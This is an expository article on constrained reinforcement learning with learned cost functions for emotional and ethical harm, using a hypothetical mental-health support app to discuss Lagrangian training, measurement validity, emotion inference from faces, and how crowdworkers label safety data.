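# Learned cost functions for emotional and ethical violations

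## How a cost function constrains a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program receives a number, the reward, for each action it takes, and over many repetitions it shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. Designers often also want to keep something else down, such as a robot's collisions or the distress of people who use a mental-health app. They can represent this with a second number, the cost, and train the program to get as much reward as possible while keeping the cost under a limit. If an instrument can measure the cost, the designer writes it into the software. Otherwise, a model has to estimate it from human or machine judgements, and the result is a learned cost function.

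Emotional and ethical violations belong to the second group. A violation here is an action that harms a person emotionally or breaches an ethical norm, whether or not anyone records it. Such actions are hard to observe, and people disagree about which ones count. Whether a cost can represent them depends on a series of assumptions, most of them about where the cost comes from. This section starts with what training does with a cost, which researchers understand much better.

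### The constrained problem

The usual model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which an action in one state leads to the next state, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the outcome of an action depends only on the current state, not on how the program reached it. A policy, written π, is the rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability. For a support app, the state might be everything the app currently has on record about the user, and the actions might be to send a prompt or to stay silent.

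A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has two more parts. One is a cost function C, which gives each action in its state a number for how serious a violation it is, and the other is a cost limit d. In the standard definitions, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, set out in a slightly more general form, the expected cumulative cost of a policy is

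$$J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,C(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step t. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps weigh less, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything that could happen while the program follows π. The expected cumulative reward $J_R(\pi)$ has the same form, with the reward in place of the cost. The problem is then

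$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

A limit on expected cumulative cost applies to an average, so it permits high-cost moments as long as lower-cost ones make up for them. Stricter limits exist, such as a limit on every step. But in *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks for comparing constrained methods, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) describe the limit on expected cumulative cost as the most widely adopted.

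Choosing a limit for a discounted total is awkward. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by restricting the cost to 0 or 1. Dividing both sides of the constraint by the sum of the discount weights then turns the limit into a rate, the share of moments at which the behaviour may occur. With γ = 0.99 the weights sum to 100, so a limit of 5 on the discounted total equals a rate of 5 per cent.

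### A support app with a limit of 5 per cent

Suppose a support app has many chances to prompt its user, and the user is vulnerable at 20 per cent of these moments. Each prompt gives a reward of 1, and silence gives 0. A prompt has a cost of 1 if the user is vulnerable and 0 otherwise, and the average cost per moment must not exceed 0.05. The example assumes that the app always detects the user's state correctly (errors would change the results) and that a prompt doesn't affect the user's next state.

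Prompts to a user who is not vulnerable are free, so the best policy sends all of them. Let q be the share of vulnerable moments at which the app prompts. Per moment,

$$J_R = 0.8 + 0.2\,q, \qquad J_C = 0.2\,q$$

The constraint 0.2q ≤ 0.05 gives q ≤ 0.25, so the app may prompt in at most a quarter of vulnerable moments. Since each prompt earns reward, the best policy prompts in exactly a quarter of them. It earns 0.85, compared with 1.00 without the constraint and 0.80 if it never prompted in vulnerable moments.

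To prompt in a quarter of identical situations, the app has to choose at random, prompting with probability one quarter. An ordinary Markov decision process never needs randomisation, but a constrained one may. According to a theorem in *Lagrangian Index Policy for Restless Bandits with Average Reward* (2024), a problem with a single constraint always has an optimal policy that randomises in at most one state, between at most two actions. Here that state is the vulnerable one, so whether a person in that condition receives a prompt on a given occasion is a matter of chance.

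The values in the cost function determine which vulnerable users receive the prompts that the limit allows. Suppose half of the vulnerable moments are mild, with a cost of 0.5 per prompt, and half are severe, with a cost of 1.5. The average cost of a prompt to a vulnerable user is still 1, but the best policy now prompts at every mild moment and at no severe one. This uses up the limit exactly (0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05) and earns a reward of 0.90. A cost function that grades severity correctly is therefore much more useful than one that only flags it. If the function grades severity wrongly, the policy prompts the wrong people, even though the measured average cost stays at the 0.05 limit.

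### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

For the app, one line of algebra is enough. With a large neural network nobody can solve the constraint directly, and the common workaround is to fold it into a single objective, the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi)-d\bigr),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the weight on cost. Training adjusts the policy to raise $\mathcal{L}$ and adjusts λ to lower it. In the version that Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, take as their baseline, one round goes as follows:

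1. Run the current policy for a while and record the rewards and costs, which gives an estimate of $J_C$.
2. Change the policy a little in the direction that raises $J_R-\lambda J_C$. In effect, each action is now worth its reward minus λ times its cost.
3. Update the multiplier, with a step size η:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\bigr)$$

If the recorded cost was above the limit, λ rises and the next round penalizes violations more heavily. If the cost was below the limit, λ falls, but never below zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls λ "a learned price of constraint violation".

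In the support app, a prompt to a vulnerable user is worth 1 − λ. While λ is below 1, this value is positive, so the app always sends the prompt, the cost is 0.2, and λ rises. When λ is above 1, the value is negative, so the app never sends it, the cost is 0, and λ falls. λ therefore settles at 1, the only value where it stops changing, with a policy whose cost is exactly the 0.05 limit. At this value, loosening the limit by 0.01 would give the app 0.01 more reward. With a limit of 0.2 or higher, the constraint would have no effect and λ would fall to 0.

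λ is an exchange rate between one particular reward and one particular cost, not a measure of how wrong a violation is. Stooke and colleagues point out that multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the right λ ten times larger. Rescaling the cost, however, changes which policies are allowed, because the limit d stays the same. If a prompt to a vulnerable user had a cost of 2 and d stayed at 0.05, the app could prompt in only an eighth of vulnerable moments.

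At λ = 1 something awkward happens. A prompt to a vulnerable user is worth exactly zero, so every value of q gives the same $\mathcal{L}$, and a designer who knew the right multiplier in advance and fixed it there would still not get the right policy. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, call the belief to the contrary the "scalarization fallacy". It has a practical side. Take η = 0.6, start at λ = 0, and let the policy adapt fully between updates. For the first twelve rounds the app prompts every vulnerable user and λ climbs by 0.09 each time. From then on the same four rounds repeat:

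| Round | λ | Prompts at vulnerable moments | Cost | λ after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.99 | all | 0.20 | 1.08 |
| 13 | 1.08 | none | 0 | 1.05 |
| 14 | 1.05 | none | 0 | 1.02 |
| 15 | 1.02 | none | 0 | 0.99 |

The cost averages the permitted 0.05 over the cycle, but no single policy in the cycle prompts in exactly a quarter of vulnerable moments. If the engineers stop training after round 12, they ship an app with four times the permitted cost. Real policies adapt gradually, so their oscillations are less regular, but they do occur. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker under a limit on its height, and within a single run it swung between walking normally and lying on the ground. The learning curve looked stable when averaged over several runs. Stooke and colleagues damp the swings by adjusting λ according to the current excess and how fast the cost is rising,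 as well as the accumulated excess.

The plain update does bound the average cost over training. Each round adds at least η($J_C$ − d) to λ, so the average excess over K rounds is at most the total growth of λ divided by ηK. In the example, that is at most 1.08/600, or about 0.002, after a thousand rounds. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) extends the argument to noisy estimates, proving that if λ grows more slowly than linearly, the long-run average of the measured cost meets the limit. The guarantee covers only measured cost because the update's only information about violations is the cost that a person or system has recorded.

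A single λ also constrains only the average cost over all states. Suppose the app's users fall into four equal groups. A policy that prompts one group at every vulnerable moment and never does so for the others has an average cost of 0.05, the same as a policy that treats all four groups alike. Engineers can train a second network to output a separate multiplier for each state, as examined in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but the oscillations then tend to get worse.

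### A cost for emotional and ethical violations

*Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning* (Keerthana and Gupta, November 2025) proposes using a CMDP to limit emotional harm from behavioural-health apps, which support people with depression, addiction or serious mental illness. Keerthana and Gupta worry that an app trained purely for engagement will push prompts at people who are in no condition to receive them. In their CMDP, the reward represents engagement or adherence to a programme, and the cost represents "ethical or emotional violations". The limit d is the tolerated amount of distress, emotionally inappropriate advice and clinically unsafe action, and it depends on the use.

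The state in their framework has three components. The first holds slow-changing facts about the user, such as a diagnosis, and the second the history of engagement. The third is a numerical summary of the user's emotional condition, which a separate model derives from the sentiment of text, the tone of voice or the user's own report. The reward is a composite:

$$R = w_{\text{eng}}\,r_{\text{eng}} + w_{\text{emo}}\,r_{\text{emo}} - w_{\text{safety}}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{safety violation}\}$$

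The first term rewards engagement, the second rewards a match between the action and the user's emotional state, and the third subtracts a fixed penalty for each violation. A violation can therefore count twice, once in this reward and once in the cost. In the support app, with a penalty of 0.4, a prompt to a vulnerable user earns 0.6, λ settles at 0.6, and the app still prompts in a quarter of vulnerable moments. The app's behavior doesn't change until the penalty passes 1. It then stops prompting vulnerable users altogether, and the limit is no longer needed.

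Keerthana and Gupta also give a toy example with two states, neutral and emotional, and two actions, engage and disengage. Engaging a neutral user earns a reward $r_0$, and engaging an emotional user incurs a cost $c_1$. They leave both as symbols and do not solve the problem; the support app is roughly their example with numbers. Their update of λ is the one above without the floor at zero. Taken literally, it would let a long run of low-cost rounds push λ below zero, and training would then reward the policy for violations. This is presumably a mistake, and it is easy to fix.

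The larger gaps are that Keerthana and Gupta report no results and do not say who labels the cost. They outline a simulation in which artificial users' emotional readiness rises after sensitive engagement and falls when the app ignores them, and they list the baselines and metrics they would use. In the simulation, a rule would raise the cost whenever action and emotion fail to match, so the programmer would decide the cost. For real users, they suggest that experts review the app's proposed interventions, but this checks the finished policy and does not explain where the cost came from. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, at least names a source of feedback for her moral agents, a "moral judge" such as a group of the system's stakeholders.

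The paper is inconsistent about guarantees. Keerthana and Gupta promise "hard safety limits" in the introduction, but a limit on expected cost is not a hard limit, as the quarter of vulnerable moments shows. They are more careful later, where they say the work would be stronger with a guarantee that the policy keeps to the cost bound with at least a stated probability, so they do not claim to have one. As a conceptual proposal, the paper is useful mainly because it represents, in one symbol, the cost function that somebody else would have to supply.

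### What an instrument does for a speed limit

In most work on constrained reinforcement learning, there is little room to dispute whether a policy broke a limit, even if the limit itself is debatable. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, the cost for speeding is 1 if the robot's velocity exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. The simulator already computes the velocity. The costs for touching a pillar or entering a hazard zone work the same way, as do those for the height and boundary limits in CRAX.

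Even then, the policy does not always stay within the limit. Tomilin and colleagues trained seven methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with a cost limit of 25 per episode and a cost function that was exactly right by construction. The weakest method kept its final policy under the limit in 25 per cent of cases. The best method, which uses the λ update described above, did so in 96 per cent but earned low rewards. Any errors in a learned cost function would be an additional source of failure.

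One could try to constrain a policy without a numerical cost. Dargasz observes that putting numbers on the outcomes of actions already leans towards consequentialism, the view that only consequences make an action right or wrong, and that no ethical theory is widely enough accepted for engineers to simply implement it. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) expresses norms as logical conditions and searches for the highest-utility policy only among those that satisfy them. This prevents one violation from being traded against another, but someone still has to write the norms, and Nashed and colleagues judge that rule sets which are both expressive and general are exceedingly difficult to produce. Engineers who train language models with Safe RLHF use a numerical cost, which they get by fitting a cost model to human judgements.

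With a speed limit, the recorded cost is also the true cost, the one that a correct measurement of the violation would give. For emotional and ethical violations that match has to be earned, and it rests on five premises:

1. There is a violation to measure. Some prompts harm the user or breach a norm and others do not, and the difference does not depend on anyone having recorded it.
2. Someone can label it. A rater, whether the user, a clinician, a paid annotator or another model, can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones well enough for the purpose.
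3. Differing labels can be combined. Where raters disagree, there is a defensible way to get from their several answers to the one number that the constraint needs.
4. A model can turn the labels into a score. The score has to be right for cases that nobody labelled, and on a scale where a limit such as 0.05 means something.
5. A limit on the score still limits the violations after training, when the policy has been through many rounds of pressure towards whatever earns high reward at a low score.

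## What counts as an emotional or ethical violation

"Emotional or ethical violation" covers several quantities, whereas a speed limit concerns only one. A particular message can rate high on one of these quantities and low on another, so even if the first premise holds, the designer might still have no single quantity to use as the cost.

### The candidates

On the emotional side, the cost in the support app could represent at least five things:

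- Distress felt now, which is the user's state just after the message arrives.
- Distress shown, such as tears, a tense voice or an upset reply. People can feel distress without showing it and show it without feeling it.
- Later deterioration. The user's depression is worse in a month than it would have been without the app.
- Growing dependence. The user turns to the app more and to friends less, perhaps quite contentedly.
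- Disrespect that the user never notices. Suppose the app sends the clinic a summary that describes the user as attention-seeking, and the user never reads it.

People disagree about whether disrespect counts as a violation if the person never notices it. Someone who thinks people can be harmed only through their experience or health will give the summary a cost of zero, but someone who thinks contempt wrongs a person even when it affects neither will not. Measurement can't settle this disagreement.

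Four kinds of wrong could count as ethical violations. Harm overlaps with the emotional list but also includes lost money and physical injury. Breaking a rule doesn't require harm. If the operator forbids advice on doses, the app breaks the rule even when its advice is correct. A breach of consent depends on what the user agreed to, so a message about drinking is fine for a user who asked for it but a breach for one who signed up for help with sleep. A wrong to a third party may leave the user better off. If the app helps someone write a tenth message to a former partner who has asked for no further contact, the person wronged isn't a user, and the app has no record of how they feel.

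Four hard cases help distinguish these. In the first, the app truthfully tells a user that her answers suggest depression and that she should see a doctor. In the second, a widower talks about his wife and cries. In the third, the app praises everything a lonely user writes, and he enjoys the praise and stops calling his friends. In the fourth, a user writes that he wants to die, and the app follows its operator's rules by replying that it can't discuss this and ending the conversation.

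| Case | Distress shown | Later deterioration | Growing dependence | Breach of the operator's rules | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest bad news | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Grief conversation | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Flattery | no | perhaps | yes | no | yes |
| Refusal in a crisis | none on record | likely | no | no | yes |

The last column is a moral judgement that some readers will dispute, most likely for flattery. If it is right, judging by the distress shown gives the wrong answer in every row, and the operator's rules miss both violations. Later deterioration matches the last column best, but nobody can observe it when the app sends the message, and it would miss the contemptuous summary and the former partner.

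If an app delivers honest bad news brutally, part of the distress is the app's fault. A sensible cost would count only the distress beyond what the kindest truthful wording would have caused, which means comparing the message with one that the app never sent.

Keerthana and Gupta use a simpler test for the mismatches that raise the cost in their simulation. They check whether the user's emotional state and the app's action have the same sign, but don't explain how an action gets its sign. If pleasant messages are positive and sombre ones negative, the test handles grief well, since a sombre reply suits a sad user. But telling a cheerful user that she may be depressed counts as a mismatch, while flattering her does not.

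### Consistent ratings and correct ones

Social scientists have long dealt with quantities that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status and teacher effectiveness. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call these constructs. Researchers have to infer them from things they can observe, such as income or pupils' test scores, and each inference rests on assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many harms attributed to unfair software come from a mismatch between the construct and what the software measures.

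Such a measurement can be assessed for reliability and construct validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same result. One statistical model of teaching gave an experienced New York teacher 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although his teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the thing it is named after. A measurement can be reliable without being valid. In *Working with Data*, Poldrack (2020) gives the extreme example of a personality test that assigns everyone the same number whatever they answer, which makes it perfectly reliable even though it measures nothing.

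*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) links reliability to random errors and validity to systematic ones. A small model shows why the difference matters for a cost. Let v be the true cost of a message and $r_i$ the rating that rater i gives it:

$$r_i = v + b + \varepsilon_i$$

All raters share the error b. Each rater also has an individual error $\varepsilon_i$, and these errors are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Averaging n ratings reduces the standard deviation of the random error to σ/√n but leaves b unchanged.

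The honest bad news has a true cost of 0, but suppose raters tend to treat any visible upset as harm, so that b = 0.5. With σ = 0.3, one rater gives about 0.5, give or take 0.3, and a hundred raters give an average of 0.5, give or take 0.03. Adding raters reduces the spread but not the bias. Jacobs and Wallach set the same condition for measuring height, where the average of many measurements approaches the true value only if the ruler is unbiased. Heights on dating websites fail this condition because both men and women overstate their height, men by more.

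Keerthana and Gupta's planned simulation includes sensor errors, but these are normally distributed with a mean of zero, which assumes b = 0. Keerthana and Gupta warn elsewhere that models of emotion may carry cultural biases, but their simulation could not reveal the damage from such biases because its errors average out.

Raters who agree may still be judging the wrong thing. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) had 637 people judge 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with the prompt that produced it. One prompt asked for red paint over a sleeping man. Raters tagged the image "violent" 28 times and "not harmful" 4 times, and several commented that people would take the paint for blood. The majority was wrong if the construct is violence depicted in the image, but may well have been right if it is the distress of someone who comes across the image without the prompt.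 One can't tell from the tags alone whether they are valid.

The same raters also let image quality affect their judgements of harm, although their instructions didn't mention it. Some described distorted faces as disturbing, and one read a distortion as a sign of pain. Jacobs and Wallach would classify this as a problem of discriminant validity, which requires that a measurement not vary with things unrelated to the construct. A distress score for the support app could have a similar problem if it rose with spelling mistakes.

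A more damaging error occurs when the measurement leaves out something that differs between groups. Jacobs and Wallach discuss software that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future care costs to estimate their need for care. But costs also depend on access to care, and Black patients had much lower costs than white patients with comparable needs. In one such model, only 18 per cent of the patients selected were Black. Measuring the distress that users show could fail in the same way. If some users have learned to hide their distress, perhaps because they fear what a clinic will do with it, their messages will look harmless and the app will prompt them more.

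How to repair a measure depends on whether the problem is validity or reliability. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) notes that a measure with poor validity may still be useful for something else, whereas one with poor reliability may rest on sound ideas and need only better execution. For example, a score for shown distress could flag conversations for a nurse even if it is unfit to be the cost. Engineers often don't check which problem they have; according to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), construct validity has received limited attention in AI evaluation.

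Emotional and ethical violations need to be defined before they can be measured. Jacobs and Wallach describe some constructs, such as fairness, as essentially contested, meaning that people understand them in different ways that may conflict. In one social science tradition, researchers don't measure such a construct until they agree on a single understanding. Jacobs and Wallach prefer a more practical rule, which lets researchers measure it if they state which understanding they chose. They add that people should debate this choice openly as a question of values, not hide it in the mathematics. By this rule, researchers could measure "depression score after a month, compared with similar people who don't use the app", but "emotional violation" is too indefinite, and replacing it with a single symbol C hides the choice of understanding.

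### Reading distress from expression

If the designer chooses the distress users feel now, the app has to infer it from what they show, because it can't observe distress directly. Keerthana and Gupta don't use faces as a signal, but psychologists have studied faces at length, and the logic of the inference is the same.

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, call inferring an emotion from a facial expression a reverse inference. An observer who sees a scowl needs the probability that the person is angry given the scowl, but experiments more often measure the probability of a scowl given anger. They set four conditions for the inference: the expected face must appear in most episodes of the emotion, it must be rare otherwise, the pattern must hold across people and settings, and independent evidence must confirm that the person was in that state. They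 found that production and perception studies almost never address the last condition, the validity of the inference.

The evidence for the first condition is also weak. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* cites a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which the expected face appeared in an average of 22 per cent of emotional episodes. Barrett and colleagues treat anything from 20 to 39 per cent as weak support. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett says that people scowl about 25 per cent of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl when they are not angry.

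In the support app, 20 per cent of moments are vulnerable ones. Suppose a telltale face appears in 22 per cent of these and, to pick a number, in 5 per cent of all others. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a user with this face is vulnerable is

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.22}{0.2\times 0.22+0.8\times 0.05}=\frac{0.044}{0.084}\approx 0.52$$

This is much better than the 20 per cent one would guess without seeing the face. But the app would be wrong about nearly half the users it flagged and miss 78 per cent of the vulnerable moments.

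People feel that they can read faces partly because they agree with each other. Adults give the expected label to one standard set of photographs about 80 per cent of the time, according to *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin*. In *Faking It Isn't Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) explain why this agreement is little evidence that the readings are correct. Two-thirds of the studies of facial perception published between 2000 and 2020 used photographs from four sources, and most of those photographs are posed. For some, the photographer told the models which muscles to move, for example to wrinkle the nose and lower the lip, without naming an emotion. Since the models were not feeling disgust, "disgust" can't be the correct reading of their state. Raters can agree only on what the face looks like, as they also do with emoticons.

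Dawel and colleagues also asked people whether the faces in these photographs looked genuine. On average across the four sources, raters judged 68 per cent of the angry faces, 72 per cent of the disgusted ones and 60 per cent of the fearful ones to be more fake than genuine, compared with 7 per cent of the happy ones. So raters can reliably name an emotion that they don't believe the person feels.

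There is serious evidence on the other side. In *Mapping the Passions*, published in the same journal issue as Barrett's review, Cowen, Sauter and colleagues (2019) seek a much richer account of emotion than the six categories on which most studies concentrate. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* describes a test on thousands of natural reactions to 2,185 short videos in North America, Europe and Japan. From the faces of everyone who watched a given video, the researchers could predict the average experience with "remarkable accuracy", but individuals varied a great deal.

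Averages are useful for limiting expected cost. If the result carried over to the app, engineers could use many users' reactions to estimate how upsetting a particular message is, and withdraw it if it is too upsetting. But the policy decides which of two users to leave alone on a given night, and engineers could not use the same method for that decision.

Self-reports are another way to measure emotion, and they don't always match the face. *Lessons Learned and Future Directions of MetaTutor* reviews research on a tutoring program that recorded several signals from its students. Face-reading software of the time matched students' own reports in 84 per cent of cases for happiness and 7 per cent for surprise. Skin conductance matched the reports 41 per cent of the time overall. Modern software would probably do better, but when the face and the report differ, either could still be wrong. Dawel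 and colleagues note that self-reports can be biased, and that some researchers doubt whether anyone can truly know how another person feels.

### Adding violations up

Even a valid judgement may not be usable as a cost in a CMDP. The constraint adds costs over turns and averages them over users, and rankings can't be meaningfully added or averaged.

Suppose everyone agrees that a tactless reply is less serious than a misleading one, and that a misleading reply is less serious than abandoning a user in a crisis. Costs of 1, 2 and 3 fit this ranking, and so do costs of 1, 2 and 10. If one policy gives two misleading replies per thousand conversations and another abandons one user in a crisis, the first policy has the higher total cost under the first set of costs (4 versus 3) but the lower total under the second (4 versus 10).

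| Policy | Cost with 1, 2, 3 | Cost with 1, 2, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Two misleading replies | 4 | 4 |
| One user abandoned | 3 | 10 |

The policy that abandons a user does better than the other policy on the first scale and far worse on the second. It would meet a limit of 5 per thousand conversations on the first scale but not on the second. If raters only rank replies, their rankings don't show which scale is right. Rating scales don't automatically solve this. Wang and colleagues' raters scored harm from 0 to 4, and researchers who average such scores assume that the step from 0 to 1 is as large as the step from 3 to 4.

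A harmless reply must also cost exactly zero. Adding 1 to the cost of every reply would leave the differences between replies unchanged, but the total would then grow with the length of the conversation, so a policy could lower its cost by ending the conversation early. If the user is in a crisis, ending early is the violation the designer wanted to prevent.

Adding up costs also treats ten hurtful messages to one person the same as one hurtful message to each of ten people. Engineers can correct for this within a single user's history by making the cost depend on a state that records earlier messages, so the tenth hurtful message can have a higher cost than the first. Correcting for it across users is harder, because the limit applies only to the average cost.

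Adding different kinds of violation into one cost requires deciding, for example, how much distress equals one breach of consent. Raters may make such comparisons without noticing. Wang and colleagues found that nudity tended to crowd out other concerns, such as stereotypes, in their raters' judgements. A CMDP can have several costs with a limit on each, which seems the better design for kinds of violation that nobody knows how to compare. The designer then has to set several limits, but doesn't have to decide how much of one kind equals a given amount of another.

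### Wrongs that nobody may budget

Some people will object to any limit above zero. A clinic could not justify humiliating a patient by saying that it was within its monthly allowance. On this view, the clinic owes each patient a duty not to humiliate them, and treating other patients well doesn't excuse a breach. The objection applies to the support app's optimal policy, which prompts users at a quarter of vulnerable moments.

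Dargasz instead treats a moral reason as a rule that produces an obligation. Her example is a robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. The robot must not push anyone off the bridge, and it must rescue anyone who has fallen into the water. When it can't do both, it follows an order of priority. It learns the rules and their order from the moral judge, who tells it after a mistake which reason it overlooked. Dargasz suggests enforcing prohibitions with shielding, which blocks forbidden actions before the robot can take them. In the support app, "this user is vulnerable" would produce an obligation not to prompt, which no amount of engagement could outweigh.

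This stops the agent from trading violations for reward, but some hard choices remain. A robot that has learned to put rescue first would push a person off a bridge to reach someone who is drowning, and Dargasz regards that as arguably sound reasoning. A fixed ranking of reasons also ignores how likely each outcome is. Dargasz discusses the neglect of consequences and their probabilities as an issue for her framework, and suggests ranking reasons by expected outcomes as a possible direction for future work.

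Defenders of budgets reply that every deployed system accepts some error rate. A robot will sometimes fail to detect the person on the bridge, and an app will sometimes fail to detect that a user is vulnerable. The app could be sure of never prompting a vulnerable user only if it prompted no one, and then it would fail the users whom a prompt would have helped. Whoever sets the detector's sensitivity therefore accepts some number of violations, whether or not they write it down as d.

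The reply is correct about errors, but it doesn't justify the optimal policy. Suppose app A recognises every vulnerable moment and prompts at a quarter of them. App B never prompts a user it recognises as vulnerable, but its detector, which raises no false alarms, misses a quarter of the vulnerable moments. Both earn a reward of 0.85 per moment at a true cost of 0.05, so they are equally good under the CMDP. But A prompted users it had recognised as vulnerable, for the sake of engagement, when it could have stayed silent. B could have spared its users only with a better detector or by prompting less overall.

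A designer who takes the objection seriously can forbid recognised violations and apply the limit only to those the app's detector misses. The limit is then a tolerance for mistakes, as it is for a medical test. Applying it requires information from a source other than the detector, which has no record of the violations it missed.

### Harm without a harmful turn

The harm from flattery builds up over many turns, but everything so far assumes that a violation happens at a single turn. Suppose each of 200 flattering messages raises a user's dependence by 0.005, on a scale where 1 means that the user has stopped spending time with other people. A rater who reads the messages one at a time and flags any harm above 0.1 will flag none of them, and will record a total cost of 0 when the true cost is 1.

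One remedy is to assess the whole conversation, or a month of use, and assign one cost at the end. In a CMDP with a discount factor of 0.99 per turn, a cost that arrives after 200 turns has a weight of only 0.13, so it barely counts toward the limit. Engineers can leave the cost undiscounted when the period has a fixed length. They also need a state that keeps enough of the history to compute the cost. Because training gets only one number for 200 messages, it takes many conversations to learn which kinds of message contributed.

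The other remedy is to spread the cost over the turns. If Φ is a measure of dependence that engineers can compute at any time, the cost of a turn can be the change it brings:

$$C_t=\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t),\qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} C_t=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel and the total equals the growth in dependence, however small the steps. The difficulty is then in defining Φ. The obvious choice, how often the user opens the app, is close to the engagement that Keerthana and Gupta want to reward. Limiting it would cap the app's success and treat a user who writes every day through a bad month as harmed. To separate dependence from useful help, Φ would have to include what the user has stopped doing elsewhere, and the app seldom has that information.

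Using later deterioration to identify violations has another problem, because people get worse for reasons unrelated to the app. Suppose 10 per cent of comparable people deteriorate within three months without the app and 12 per cent with it, and the app prevents deterioration in no one. Then the app caused the deterioration in two of every twelve users who got worse. A randomised trial of chatbot use can detect the difference of two percentage points, but a rater with the twelve complete histories still could not be sure which two to label as violations.

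## Who labels the violations

A cost model learns from cases that somebody has already judged. For the support app, someone has to read its messages and decide which are violations. The designer could ask paid crowdworkers, the users who received the messages, clinicians, or another AI model that applies written rules. These raters have different information and tend to miss different things.

| Rater | Sees | Is likely to miss | Costs |
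|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker | One exchange, or at most a transcript | The user's history, and harms that the instructions don't list | A modest hourly wage, plus training and checking |
| User | Their own feelings, history and circumstances | Harm that comes later, and whatever the software did out of sight | Almost nothing per rating |
| Clinician | A transcript, read with knowledge of how illnesses develop | What happened to the user afterwards | Professional fees, for people with few hours to spare |
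| AI model | A transcript of almost any length | Harms that the rules omit, and those its own training favours | Computing time, plus the work of writing and testing the rules |

### Crowdworkers

Crowdworkers label large amounts of data for pay, usually without special knowledge of the subject. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), from Peking University, used 70 crowdworkers to judge a chatbot's answers. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used the same scheme to label the data for its cost model.

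The questions came mostly from conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. Ji and colleagues kept only the opening question of each conversation, adding context where it was too terse to understand, and a small language model, Alpaca-7B, wrote several answers to each. The crowdworkers then worked in two stages:

1. They read a question and an answer together and checked the pair against 14 categories of harm. These include hate speech, privacy violation, self-harm, child abuse and "non-violent unethical behavior" such as lying or bullying. A pair gets the label "safe" only if it poses no risk in any category.
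2. They compared several answers to the same question and ranked them twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe answer has to come above every unsafe one.

Because the label applies to the pair, a dangerous question can be part of a safe pair if the answer removes the danger. The helpfulness ranking leaves out ethics, so detailed instructions for making methamphetamine count as very helpful and extremely harmful. Crowdworkers seem to find two separate questions easier than one mixed question. When Dai and colleagues asked for a single ranking, raters agreed 61.65 per cent of the time, compared with 69.00 per cent for helpfulness alone and 66.53 per cent for safety alone.

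In the larger version of the BeaverTails dataset, an average of 3.34 crowdworkers labelled each pair. They agreed on the safe or unsafe label in 81.68 per cent of cases but on the harmlessness ranking in only 60.91 per cent, where chance would give about 50. They apparently found it much easier to say whether an answer was harmful than which of two answers was worse. This is a problem for a learned cost function, because the support app needs one that can identify which prompts do the most harm.

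A contractor employed the crowdworkers full-time, at an estimated USD 7.02 to 9.09 an hour. Ji and colleagues compare this with Beijing's minimum wage of USD 3.55 an hour. Dai and colleagues describe the same pay as 1.98 to 2.56 times the "local hourly average", but those are the ratios to the minimum wage, so "average" is probably a mistake.

About 200 people applied to do the labelling, and the 70 who got the job had matched the researchers' answers on at least 90 per cent of a test. The contractor's supervisors checked each batch of labels. The researchers then sampled at least a tenth of the batch and accepted it only if they agreed with at least 90 per cent of the sample. They rejected every batch for the first two weeks. Researchers and crowdworkers disagreed, for example, about whether a factually wrong answer is harmful and how a chatbot should handle gun control. Agreement rose from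 60–70 per cent to 88–92 per cent over two months, helped by the switch from one stage to two.

So the labels record how well 70 people learned to apply the researchers' standard. In the earlier model of ratings, this kind of training reduces each rater's individual error and moves the shared error b towards the researchers' own. Ji and colleagues say they did not demand full agreement partly because doing so risked adding more of their own bias. They also acknowledge that their crowdworkers have similar cultural backgrounds.

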